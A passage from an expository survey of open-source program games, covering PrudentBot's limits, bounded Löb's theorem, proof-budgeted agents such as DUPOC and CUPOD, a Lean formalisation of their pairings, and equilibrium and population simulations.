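Barasz and colleagues reply that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice. They expect it to meet agents that ignore predictions, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that respond to them sensibly, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They do not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but leave open how to make this argument precise.

The reply is convincing for a single game, since nobody who wants a high payoff has a reason to submit TrollBot, but it is less convincing for a tournament in which one player can enter several programs. That player's TrollBots could reward opponents for cooperating with the player's DefectBots.

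PrudentBot also fails to cooperate with some opponents that are not contrived. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot.

The same thing happens with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA:

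| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot using PA+1, against DefectBot | C | C | D | D |
| DefectBot check | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| PrudentBot against this FairBot | C | C | D | D |
| This FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | D |

Both programs defect and get 1 each. The original FairBot cooperates with this opponent and gets 2. FairBot does better than PrudentBot here, although Arbital's *Modal combat* states that PrudentBot dominates FairBot.

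Barasz and colleagues note that the DefectBot check can use a much stronger system than PA+1, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents and is just as safe. But if the check uses PA+n, PrudentBot still defects against a FairBot that uses PA+n. The players could avoid this by agreeing in advance on which systems to use, but PrudentBot was supposed to make such agreements unnecessary.

The other player can also solve the problem by writing a program that is easier to predict. In a discussion of the results, LaVictoire described a variant of FairBot that looks for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that it defects, in stronger and stronger systems, and acts on the first proof it finds. Against DefectBot, the variant finds a proof of defection in PA, so it stops there and defects. PA+1 can prove this, so PrudentBot cooperates with the variant, even though the variant sometimes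 uses much stronger systems.

The search for a best modal agent has since slowed. A comment on Arbital's page concludes that the evidence is against any deeply useful notion of optimality for modal agents. The commenter now prefers to study decision theory with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proofs are found.

### Games with several cooperative outcomes

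In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (C, C) is the obvious outcome to aim for, but other games have several good outcomes, and the players may disagree about which is best. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot can turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but they do not show how to solve that problem.

For example, suppose two players each choose A or B. If they choose differently, both get 0. If both choose A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, these payoffs are reversed. Each player submits a program that first looks for a proof that the opponent will choose the player's favourite option. If it finds one, it chooses that option too. Otherwise it looks for a proof that the opponent will choose the other option, and chooses that option if it finds one. If it finds neither proof, it chooses the favourite.

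| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's program | A | B | A |
| Player 2's program | B | A | B |

From world 2 onwards, neither program has chosen the same option at every lower world, so neither program's choice is provable. Each program therefore chooses its own player's favourite, and both players get 0. If both programs looked for a proof of A first, they would both choose A at every world. The outcome depends on the order in which the programs consider the options, and each player has a reason to put their own favourite first.

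*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes that each player prepare a list of acceptable outcomes. The list begins with the outcome the player considers fair, such as payoffs of 100 and 100, and continues with outcomes worse for both players, such as 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. Players with slightly different ideas of fairness can then agree on an outcome further down their lists. Both lose a little, but neither gains by adopting a more self-serving idea of fairness. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies what happens when programs fail to coordinate, and notes that earlier work on program games focused on their equilibria.

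*Modal Combat for arbitrary games* extends the definition of modal agents to any finite game and finds that some games have no equilibrium between them. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents, there is a modal agent that beats them all. At each world it makes the choice that would have beaten its opponent at the previous world. Once the opponent's choice has settled, this agent wins at every later world. (To count as a modal agent, it must stop adjusting at some point, but this can be after all the opponents in the set have settled.)

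Choosing a modal agent at random does not help much. For any such random choice, some finite set of agents contains the chosen one with probability as close to 1 as desired, so the other player can win almost every time. The problem disappears if the agents themselves can randomise, because both can then choose heads with probability one half.

Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not always the best outcome. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots still form an equilibrium and get 2 each, but the players would average 5 each if they took turns exploiting each other.

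The post shows how modal agents can arrange this without communicating. Player 1 chooses at random between two agents that act differently at world 0. Player 2 chooses at random between two agents that respond to that action in opposite ways. World 0 never determines the real outcome, so the action there is only a signal. Whichever agents the players choose, one exploits the other, and each player is equally likely to be the exploiter.

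This simple version is not an equilibrium, because DefectBot exploits both of player 1's agents. The post repairs it with an infinite series of increasingly complex agents, each of which defects unless simpler agents in the series can exploit its opponent. The resulting equilibrium gives each player 5 on average. The post also proves that if the agents' rank is limited, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2 on average. It leaves open whether, when modal agents can randomise, every game has an equilibrium where no other choice of strategies would make every player better off.

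## Agents with a limited proof budget

FairBot and PrudentBot look for proofs of any length, so their searches may never end. A program in a program game has to halt and return an action. Critch and colleagues therefore study FairBot with a proof budget k. They call it DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
def DUPOC_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, "the opponent returns C on DUPOC_k's source"):
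        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Its mirror image is CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
def CUPOD_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, "the opponent returns D on CUPOD_k's source"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

If the proof system is sound, DUPOC is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. CUPOD never exploits an opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects, but other agents can exploit it. The agent that lost to AntiBot in an earlier case was a CUPOD with budget k/2.

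The budget can change what a program does even against the simplest opponents. DefectBot always returns D, but no proof of this fits into ten symbols. CUPOD(10) therefore cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, while DefectBot gets 3. CUPOD(10⁹) has enough room for the proof, so it defects and both get 1. DUPOC makes the opposite mistake when its budget is too small, so DUPOC(10) defects against CooperateBot, while DUPOC(10⁹) cooperates.

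What DUPOC(k) does against a copy of itself is harder to see. Working up from small budgets doesn't help, because DUPOC(k)'s action doesn't depend on what DUPOC does with any smaller budget. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but it gives no limit on the length of the proof, and DUPOC(k) cooperates only if the proof fits within k.

### Löb's theorem with proof lengths

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of lengths. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". In its simplest form, the theorem is:

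If PA proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that PA proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

The theorem also holds with a smaller budget in the box, such as k/2, provided that the budget grows fast enough with k. Critch's proof requires four things of the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols. Standard PA writes 5 as 0′′′′′, so merely naming DUPOC(k) would take more than k symbols. Binary notation solves this problem.
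- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long expression only once.
- It can check its own proofs at a moderate cost. If φ has a proof of n symbols, the system must be able to prove that φ has such a proof, and this second proof must not be too much longer than n.

Critch and colleagues assume that the cost of checking a proof is proportional to its length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove, for a specific system based on PA, that the cost grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and they don't need abbreviations. This weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs far shorter than k.

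The proof of the bounded theorem resembles the unbounded one, but it has to add up lengths. Suppose that checking a proof of n symbols takes at most e × n symbols, for some constant e. As before, the proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, but there is now one for each k:

S(k) ↔ (if S(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k))

Assume that PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. The argument then runs as follows:

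1. By definition, S(k) implies "if S(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k)". PA proves this for all k at once. Applying it to a particular k means writing k down, so the proof for that k has a fixed length plus a multiple of log k.
2. Suppose that S(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. Then the statement that it has such a proof has a proof too, of at most e√k symbols.
3. Joining the proofs from steps 1 and 2 to the proof of S(k) gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most √k + e√k, plus a constant and a multiple of log k. For large k, this is less than k.
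4. So p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, and by assumption p(k) is true.
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that, for all large k, if S(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then p(k) is true. This is S(k), by definition.
6. Steps 1 to 5 form a single PA proof that S(k) holds for all large k. For any particular k, S(k) therefore has a proof whose length is a constant plus a multiple of log k. For large k, this is less than √k.
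7. By steps 5 and 6, p(k) is true for all large k.

In the unbounded proof, the same box covers proofs of every length, but here the budget inside S(k) has to be much smaller than k. If S(k) also allowed k symbols, the proof in step 3 would be longer than k, and the assumption about p(k) would not apply. The budget must also grow faster than log k, or step 6 would fail. The square root of k meets both requirements.

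It also matters that PA proves the steps for all k at once, because separate proofs for each k might get longer as k grows and never fit within the budget.

The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied the lengths of proofs about bounded consistency. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a blog post about the new theorem, Critch explains that those results did not quite apply because the agents' source code often refers to the lengths of proofs about the agents themselves. Most of the work went into handling this self-reference.

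### How large the budget must be

Nobody knows how large k must be for two copies of DUPOC(k) to cooperate. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks for an explicit bound in a standard proof system. As a first step, he suggests running bounded proof searches in a weak system for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The argument above may guarantee cooperation only for enormous budgets. Suppose checking a proof of n symbols took n¹⁶ symbols, and S(k) had a budget of (log₂ k)² instead of √k. The check in step 2 would then take (log₂ k)³² symbols, which is less than k only when k is above 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Two agents might still cooperate with much smaller budgets, because there may be shorter proofs than the one the argument uses.

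Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a more basic worry about an early draft of Critch's paper. PA's axioms are also true of structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". If the threshold K were one of these numbers, no real agent could have a large enough budget. But the proof obtains K by comparing functions such as √k and log k, rather than from PA, so K is an ordinary finite number, though nobody has calculated it.

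### DUPOC and CUPOD against themselves

Let p(k) be the statement that DUPOC(k) returns C when given its own source code. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC(k) finds it and returns C. PA can verify this from the source code for every k, so the bounded theorem applies. PA therefore proves p(k) for all large k, and the proof for each particular k easily fits within the budget. For these k, both copies of DUPOC(k) find the proof, and the outcome is (C, C).

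The same argument with D in place of C shows that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large. With a tiny budget they would find no proof and would therefore cooperate, so a greater ability to analyse each other reduces each agent's payoff from 2 to 1.

Most people in the survey described earlier expected DUPOC to defect against itself. Critch had reported in 2016 that he and all of the dozens of people he had asked got the question wrong at first. Those who did predict cooperation gave invalid reasons, such as that cooperating was better for the programs. Many readers also expected CUPOD to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

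Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions planning to reveal their inner workings first adopt policies more like DUPOC's. Two institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Greater openness could then let them predict defection, and the prediction would be self-fulfilling.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate even if they run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. One might object that either copy would do better to print D and get 3, since what it prints can't affect the other. Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible, because no program can defect against DUPOC while DUPOC cooperates. A player could submit a program that prints D, but DUPOC would then be analysing different source code and would find no proof of cooperation.

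The result does not require deterministic agents. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, that probability is at least 0.8, and it is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

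### G-fairness

Suppose two players submit DUPOC with different budgets, one DUPOC(m) and the other DUPOC(n), where n has more than m digits. The source code of DUPOC(n) contains the number n, so DUPOC(m) could not even write out its opponent's source within its budget.

Critch solves this by letting the budget grow with the length of the opponent's source code. Let G be an increasing function. An agent A with parameter k is G-fair if PA proves the following for every opponent, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's source:

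If "the opponent cooperates with A" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, then A cooperates with the opponent.

If G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair agents there is a threshold such that they cooperate with each other whenever both of their parameters are above it. If the work needed to check a proof is proportional to its length, any G(ℓ) greater than 6ℓ² is enough. An opponent with 1,000 symbols of source code then adds about six million symbols to the budget.

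The agents can be written differently and even follow different rules. CooperateBot counts as G-fair because it cooperates with everyone. A DUPOC whose budget grows this way is both G-fair and unexploitable.

DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify within its budget, so it rewards cooperation that is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues add that it also rewards programs that reward such cooperation, since these are the G-fair agents. They ask under what conditions a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until every member is G-fair.

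CUPOD is not G-fair, although it cooperates with every opponent that provably cooperates with it. If PA is sound and proves that the opponent cooperates, CUPOD's search for a proof of defection must fail. But PA can't prove that this holds for every k, because it would have to rule out an opponent that provably cooperates and also provably defects, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

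### Agents that prove "if" statements

DUPOC tries to prove that its opponent cooperates. It doesn't ask whether the opponent's cooperation depends on its own. Critch and colleagues define two agents that do:

- CIMCIC(k) stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It cooperates if it can prove "if CIMCIC cooperates with the opponent, the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC". Otherwise it defects.
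- DIMCID(k) stands for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent". It defects if it can prove "if DIMCID cooperates with the opponent, the opponent defects against DIMCID". Otherwise it cooperates.

CIMCIC is unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent must cooperate too.

A CIMCIC is willing to cooperate with another CIMCIC only if the other will cooperate too. When the two are exact copies, each tries to prove "if CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC, then CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC". This statement is true by logic alone, so both copies cooperate as soon as their budget is large enough to write it out and prove it.

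We need the bounded theorem to prove that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other. Suppose "both programs cooperate" has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Adding a few lines to this proof gives a proof of the statement that each program searches for. For large k, both of these proofs fit within k symbols, so both programs cooperate. The bounded theorem, with k/2 as the budget in the box, then shows that they do cooperate for all large k.

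Without a budget, CIMCIC would make the same decisions as FairBot, by the same reasoning as for Payor's agent in an earlier case.

Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. This corrects an answer that Critch and colleagues gave in 2022, in a footnote to an exercise they marked as easy. They said that DIMCID defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. Their answer seems plausible because DIMCID looks like a sensible way to avoid exploitation, and CooperateBot never defects, whatever DIMCID does.

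Let P be "DIMCID defects against the opponent" and let Q be "the opponent defects against DIMCID". DIMCID tries to prove "if not P, then Q", which is logically equivalent to "P or Q". The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k/2 symbols.
2. A few more symbols turn it into a proof of "P or Q", which fits within k when k is large.
3. DIMCID finds a proof of "P or Q" and defects, so P is true.
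4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 for all large k. By the bounded theorem, P is true for all large k.

The proof never uses Q, so it holds whatever the opponent does. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID proves "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects", which is true only because DIMCID does not cooperate. A later case shows that an agent that chooses its own action by proof can go wrong in the same way.

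DIMCID defects when it proves a statement that begins "if I cooperate", and defecting makes any such statement true. CIMCIC avoids this problem because cooperating does not make its "if" statement true.

Critch had found the right answer years earlier. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1*, he introduced the same rule under the name IndignationBot, describing it as indignant at opponents who would defect if it cooperated. The later post on the bounded theorem states that IndignationBot defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. The 2022 paper, of which Critch was the lead author, contradicts this.

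The correction also settles the outcome between DIMCID and DUPOC, which the 2022 paper left open. For large k, DIMCID always defects, so DUPOC can't prove that DIMCID cooperates and defects too, which gives (D, D).

### DUPOC against CUPOD

DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) each look for a proof about the other. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when k is large, but they could not prove it. DUPOC is unexploitable, so (C, D) is impossible. That leaves three possible outcomes, listed here with DUPOC's action first:

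- (C, C), if DUPOC finds a proof that CUPOD's search fails.
- (D, D), if CUPOD finds a proof that DUPOC's search fails.
- (D, C), if neither search succeeds.

Exchanging C and D turns DUPOC into CUPOD and vice versa, so by symmetry the two programs should take opposite actions. This excludes (C, C) and (D, D).

Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. Exchanging the letters in the two programs does not exchange them in the proof checker both programs use. For example, if the proof system represents C by 0 and D by 0′, a statement about D is one symbol longer than the corresponding statement about C. DUPOC might then find a proof about C with exactly k symbols, while CUPOD runs out of budget searching for the matching proof about D.

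Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to PA, which we can write as c and d, to stand for cooperation and defection. They also add the axiom

(c = 0 and d = 1) or (c = 1 and d = 0)

together with a second version of it in which c and d have changed places. The axioms therefore determine that the actions are 0 and 1, but not which is which.

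Exchanging c and d throughout any proof in this system gives an equally long proof of the statement with c and d exchanged. Each logical step is still valid, because the rules of logic don't depend on which symbols appear. The axioms of PA don't mention c or d, and each version of the new axiom turns into the other. So a statement has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the exchanged statement does.

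Another difficulty is that a sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by its code number. Exchanging c and d doesn't change that number, so the new sentence would still be about the original programs. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that calculates its code number from c and d. Exchanging c and d then turns the expression for DUPOC into the expression for CUPOD.

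The outcome then follows quickly:

1. DUPOC looks for a proof of "CUPOD returns C on DUPOC's source". CUPOD looks for a proof of "DUPOC returns D on CUPOD's source". Exchanging the actions and the programs turns either statement into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, CUPOD would return D, although DUPOC had proved that it returns C. This is impossible in a sound system.
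3. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC returns D and CUPOD returns C.

The outcome is (D, C) for every k. With Howard's payoffs, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. The difference in payoffs between the two actions doesn't affect the argument, because neither program refers to payoffs. More generally, any program in this framework takes the opposite action to its mirror image when the two play each other.

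Duclaux and colleagues proved this for their own proof system, whereas the 2022 conjecture covered every system that meets Critch's conditions. In a system that treats C and D differently, the two searches might not succeed or fail together. But players can choose a symmetrical system when they write their programs.

CUPOD does cooperate here, so the statement DUPOC tries to prove is true. DUPOC fails to prove it because CUPOD cooperates only when its own search fails, and a proof that this search fails would not fit within k. Similar difficulties leave the outcomes of some other pairings undecided.

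### The cost of searching for proofs

The results so far concern which proofs exist, not how long it takes to find them. A search that tries every string in turn takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, while checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length.

Critch and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't have to search in this order. The bounded theorem depends only on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists, so the agent can try promising proofs first. If two DUPOCs start with the known proof that DUPOC cooperates with itself, they cooperate within a fraction of a second.

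To use this shortcut, the two programmers must agree on some details in advance, because a proof about a program depends on its source code and on the language in which the agent writes proofs. A stored proof therefore works only if the opponent's implementation is close enough to the one the proof describes. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between allowing different implementations and finding proofs quickly.

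This brings back some of CliqueBot's fragility in a milder form. If an opponent adds a comment to its source code, DUPOC's stored proof may no longer apply, but DUPOC can search for another. In practice it would need good heuristics to find one, because a blind search would take far too long. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a DUPOC written with the search tools of a proof assistant could cooperate with a copy of itself on an ordinary computer. They leave open how different the two implementations could be.

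Changing the order of the search helps only when there is a proof to find. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DUPOC(k) has to reject every string of up to k symbols before it defects. It could save time by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects and stopping if it finds one, as LaVictoire's variant of FairBot does. But it would still have to complete the search against an opponent whose action has no proof within the budget. Supporters of simulation argue that running the opponent's code takes less computation than searching for proofs about it. A later case examines agents that simulate their opponents.

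## Outcomes between programs checked by machine

Arguments about programs that search for proofs about each other are easy to get wrong. The wrong answer about DIMCID went uncorrected in print for four years, although the correct proof takes only four steps. In 2026, researchers began checking such arguments with the proof assistant Lean.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reported the first results. Levine credits it to Duclaux and others. The paper covers nine programs, which form 45 pairings if each also plays a copy of itself. The researchers wrote Lean proofs of the outcomes by hand. They also built a pipeline of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean theorem about how it plays. The pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems on its own.

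In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a larger library with twelve programs and 78 pairings, and proved the outcomes of 69 pairings. Berns's separate Lean formalisation covers modal agents, which have no budgets, so it does not involve proof lengths.

### What Lean checks

The library uses proofs at two levels. The programs search for proofs in PA with two extra symbols for the actions, the symmetrical system described in the previous case. The researchers prove in Lean what those searches would find. Nobody runs the searches, because they would take far too long.

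Some of the theorems hold for every budget, such as the theorem that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot. Others hold only for budgets above some threshold, such as the theorem that DUPOC(k) cooperates with CooperateBot. Lean confirms that the threshold exists, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, the limit on how much longer a proof becomes when the system checks it. Until the agents proved this limit, the result that DUPOC cooperates with itself was conditional.

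Lean checks these lines, so readers don't need to, and the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. But readers do have to trust ten definitions and the existing logic library the work builds on. The definitions cover things like the axioms of the proof system, the length of a proof, and what it means for a program to play an action. If the definition of length were wrong, the theorems would still be valid, but they would describe programs with a different kind of budget.

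### The nine undecided pairings

All nine undecided pairings involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, the two programs in the library that cooperate only if they find a proof. One of them pits DUPOC against CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CUPOD:

```
def CupodTrollBot_k(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, "the opponent is CUPOD_k"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

DUPOC is not CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. The statement DUPOC tries to prove, that CupodTrollBot cooperates, is therefore true. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only if its search fails, so DUPOC has to prove, within k symbols, that a search with the same budget k finds nothing. If such a proof fits, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects and exploits CupodTrollBot's cooperation.

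AntiBot showed that a proof of this kind does not always fit. That doesn't settle whether it fits here.

DUPOC has the same difficulty with DBot, which simulates its opponent against DefectBot and then plays the opposite of the opponent's move. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To prove that DBot cooperates, DUPOC must prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.

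Critch and colleagues had narrowed a game between CUPOD and CIMCIC to three possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on each program's search for a proof. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If CIMCIC fails and CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove each of these implications, but they do not prove which case occurs.

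### How long a proof of consistency must be

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails would yield a proof of Con(n), for n slightly below k:

1. Suppose the system had a proof of a contradiction, a little shorter than k symbols.
2. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would prove "DUPOC is CUPOD" within k symbols.
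3. CupodTrollBot's search would then succeed. So if the search fails, there is no such contradiction.

The system can carry out this argument itself in a few lines. So if DUPOC's proof fits within k symbols, the system proves in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that shows whether this is possible.

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) surveys what logicians know about the length of such proofs. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. The argument uses a sentence stating that it has no proof of at most n symbols itself. A proof that short would make the sentence false, so in a sound system the sentence is true and all its proofs are longer than n symbols. The sentence also follows from a statement like Con(n) by a short argument, so Con(n) can't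 have a very short proof either. For one kind of proof system, a later result raises the minimum to roughly n/log² n.

*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) notes that PA has proofs of Con(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n, even though the number of candidate proofs to check grows exponentially. These proofs use the fact that a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA can't define truth for all formulas, but it can do so for formulas up to a given complexity. It can then prove that the axioms are true and that each step preserves truth, so no proof of n symbols ends in a contradiction.

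DUPOC needs a proof of at most about n symbols, and n lies between these limits. If ε were ½ and the polynomial were n², for example, the shortest proof for n = 1,000,000 would have between a thousand and a trillion symbols, and DUPOC would need one of at most about a million. Pudlák mentions some systems with an upper limit proportional to n, but even a proof of 2n symbols would be too long. The answer could therefore depend on details such as how symbols are counted in a system.

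Predicting an opponent that searches for proofs in a stronger system may be much harder. Pudlák conjectures that if system T proves that system S is consistent, then S has no polynomial-length proofs that T is free of short contradictions. Proving this conjecture would show that P ≠ NP.

### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot could work with a budget. Their version gives each of PrudentBot's two checks a budget of k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues count the question as answered because this program exists and they have worked out how it plays. But whether it does what PrudentBot was designed to do depends on the open question about consistency.

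To cooperate with DUPOC, PrudentBot must prove that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, which again means proving that a search with budget k fails. If no such proof fits within PrudentBot's budget, PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including itself, and is no better than DefectBot. If the proofs fit, it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC, itself and a program called EBot, and still defects against CooperateBot.

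The original PrudentBot avoided this problem by using the stronger system PA+1 for its DefectBot check. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. This is true in their framework, where all programs share one proof system. In general, though, a larger budget and a stronger system both look promising. A polynomially larger budget for the DefectBot check would leave room for the proofs that Pudlák describes. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it can prove Con(n) for any particular n in about log n symbols.

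### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues next studied which programs players would choose from a library of eight. It contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that simulate their opponents:

- TitForTatBot does what its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
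- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, an auxiliary program that copies what its opponent does against it.

A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The table gives the row program's payoff against each opponent, which also shows what both programs did. In the pairings marked with an asterisk, the outcome depends on whether the budget is large enough for a proof that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that it isn't.

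| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| DUPOC | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
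| CUPOD | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Players may choose a program at random. An equilibrium here means only that neither player gains by switching to another of the eight programs.

There are 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all the others can be built by mixing. They fall into three groups:

- In 16 of them, both players always cooperate and get 2.
- In one, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.
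- In four, both players always defect and get 0. They use DefectBot, either alone or mixed with OBot.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The only other programs a player can submit in such an equilibrium are CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against TitForTatBot and DUPOC, so if CooperateBot's probability were above 2/3, switching to DefectBot would give more than the equilibrium payoff of 2. OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DUPOC. If CooperateBot's probability is 2/3, TitForTatBot's can therefore be at most 2/9, because above that, switching to OBot would give more than 2. That leaves 1/9 for DUPOC, and no other mix allows less.

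### Which programs survive in a population

A population may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become more common. All 1,000 populations, each started with random proportions of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, with a final share of at least 15%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 of them.

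The three survivors cooperate with one another, so they earn the same and can coexist in many proportions. But CooperateBot and TitForTatBot need DUPOC to survive, because DefectBot could invade a population of CooperateBots and OBot could invade a population of TitForTatBots. None of the eight programs earns more than DUPOC in a population of DUPOCs.

The results change somewhat with the choice of library. Removing CUPOD doesn't change how many populations reach full cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot reduces the share that do to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot defects only against an exact copy of DUPOC. It cooperates with DefectBot, so DefectBot gets 3 against it while DUPOC gets 0. Once DUPOC is rare among DefectBots and OBots, it earns a positive payoff only when it meets another DUPOC, and it recovers very slowly. When the library also includes CIMCIC, which DupocTrollBot doesn't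 recognise, and CIMCIC's mirror image, all populations reach full cooperation again.

The default assumption about undecided pairings favours DUPOC, because it lets DUPOC exploit DBot and EBot. If the proofs do fit, DUPOC cooperates with both instead and gets 2 rather than 3. Two more partly cooperative equilibria then appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still at full defection when the simulation ends.

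The simulations also leave out PrudentBot and the cost of searching for proofs, both of which could change which programs survive.

### When programs only partly know their opponents

So far, each program has read its opponent's exact source code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, where a program instead receives a belief, which is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. The actual opponent determines which belief the program receives.

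A caution parameter α between 0 and 1 adapts each program to this setting. The program works out separately for each possible opponent whether it would cooperate, then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α.

Unlike the original, the adapted DUPOC can be exploited. Suppose α is 0.6 and the opponent is DefectBot, but the belief gives DefectBot a probability of only 0.3 and divides the remaining 0.7 among programs that provably cooperate. DUPOC then cooperates and gets −1 even though its proofs are all correct, because none of them is about the program it faces.

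Cooperation is impossible if the beliefs reveal too little. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always switch to a program that takes any chosen action on a given belief, without changing the opponent's belief. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which players don't randomise have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

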